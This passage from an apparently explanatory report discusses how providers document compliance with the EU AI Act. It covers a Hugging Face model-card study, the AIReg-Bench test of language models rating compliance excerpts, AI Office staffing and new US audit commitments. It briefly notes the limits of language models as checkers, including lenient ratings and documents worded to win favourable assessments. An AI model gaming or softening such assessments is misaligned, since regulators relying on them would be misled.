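In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched a much larger collection, more than 4.2 million documentation cards on Hugging Face, for references to the AI Act. The cards came from repositories created up to 2 September 2026. Two people independently sorted the matches and agreed on 95% of the cards. Only 1,394 cards (0.033%) contained a relevant mention, and 1,129 of these (81%) claimed compliance or assigned responsibility for it, often in a sentence or two. The statements focused more on who was responsible than on how anyone had complied.

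The study is better evidence that developers rarely connect their public documentation to the law than that they rarely comply with it. The researchers counted only English-language cards that named the Act, so they would have missed a card that contained all the right information without mentioning it. Most of the models on Hugging Face are also far too small to pose systemic risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also describe earlier work by Mamirov and colleagues, who compared 100 model cards with the Act's documentation list for high-risk systems. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked information on safety.

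Public documents can show whether a company has met a duty to publish something. They can also expose contradictions, such as a system card and a later blog post giving different scores for the same test. But neither these documents nor the Foundation Model Transparency Index can be used to judge the private file. A well-written system card, for example, doesn't show that the raw data behind it still exists.

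The few outsiders who have seen private records found problems. At OpenAI, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked with transcripts that lacked exact times. The AI Office was reportedly dissatisfied with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered, but this is only weak evidence of poor records, since a company may volunteer much less than it has. Nobody outside the companies and the Commission can yet say how good a typical Measure 10.1 file is.

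### Experts, language models and auditors

The AI Office may not have enough people to judge these files thoroughly. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

Language models could do some of the reading. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely ten models' ratings matched those of legal experts. Hardly any real documentation under the Act is public, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts about invented systems for purposes such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. They steered about two thirds of the excerpts towards breaking a rule. Three legal experts and the ten models then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each excerpt was to comply with one article of the Act.

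The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini was too lenient, scoring higher than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and lower on only 2%. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh and critical, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall.

The experts often disagreed with one another too. One expert gave an excerpt about credit scoring a 1, meaning very unlikely to comply, while two gave it a 5, meaning very likely. The median expert's score is therefore an uncertain standard to compare a model against. A provider can't be sure how an official will judge its file either, which is another reason to include the evidence as well as the conclusions.

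These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. But the benchmark covers the rules for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, and each excerpt concerns a single article. The models also read only descriptions, so if a developer writes that it tested its filter on 200 messages, they can't tell whether the test took place. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could word their documents to get a favourable assessment.

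Language models are more useful for work that a person can check quickly. A model could search all of Alder's file for conflicting parameter counts or safety claims with no matching test record, and an official could confirm each finding in a minute. It would be unwise to let a provider's own model judge the provider's file.

In the United States, private auditors are about to take on part of this work. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply.

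An auditor inside the company can ask for any transcript and watch how long staff take to find it, which no reader of public documents can do. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit is more credible if the contract lets the auditor pick the samples and give the full report to regulators.

Auditors who accept this work may find it harder to work for the European Commission afterwards. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Few people are qualified to test frontier models, so the companies and the Commission could compete for the same people.
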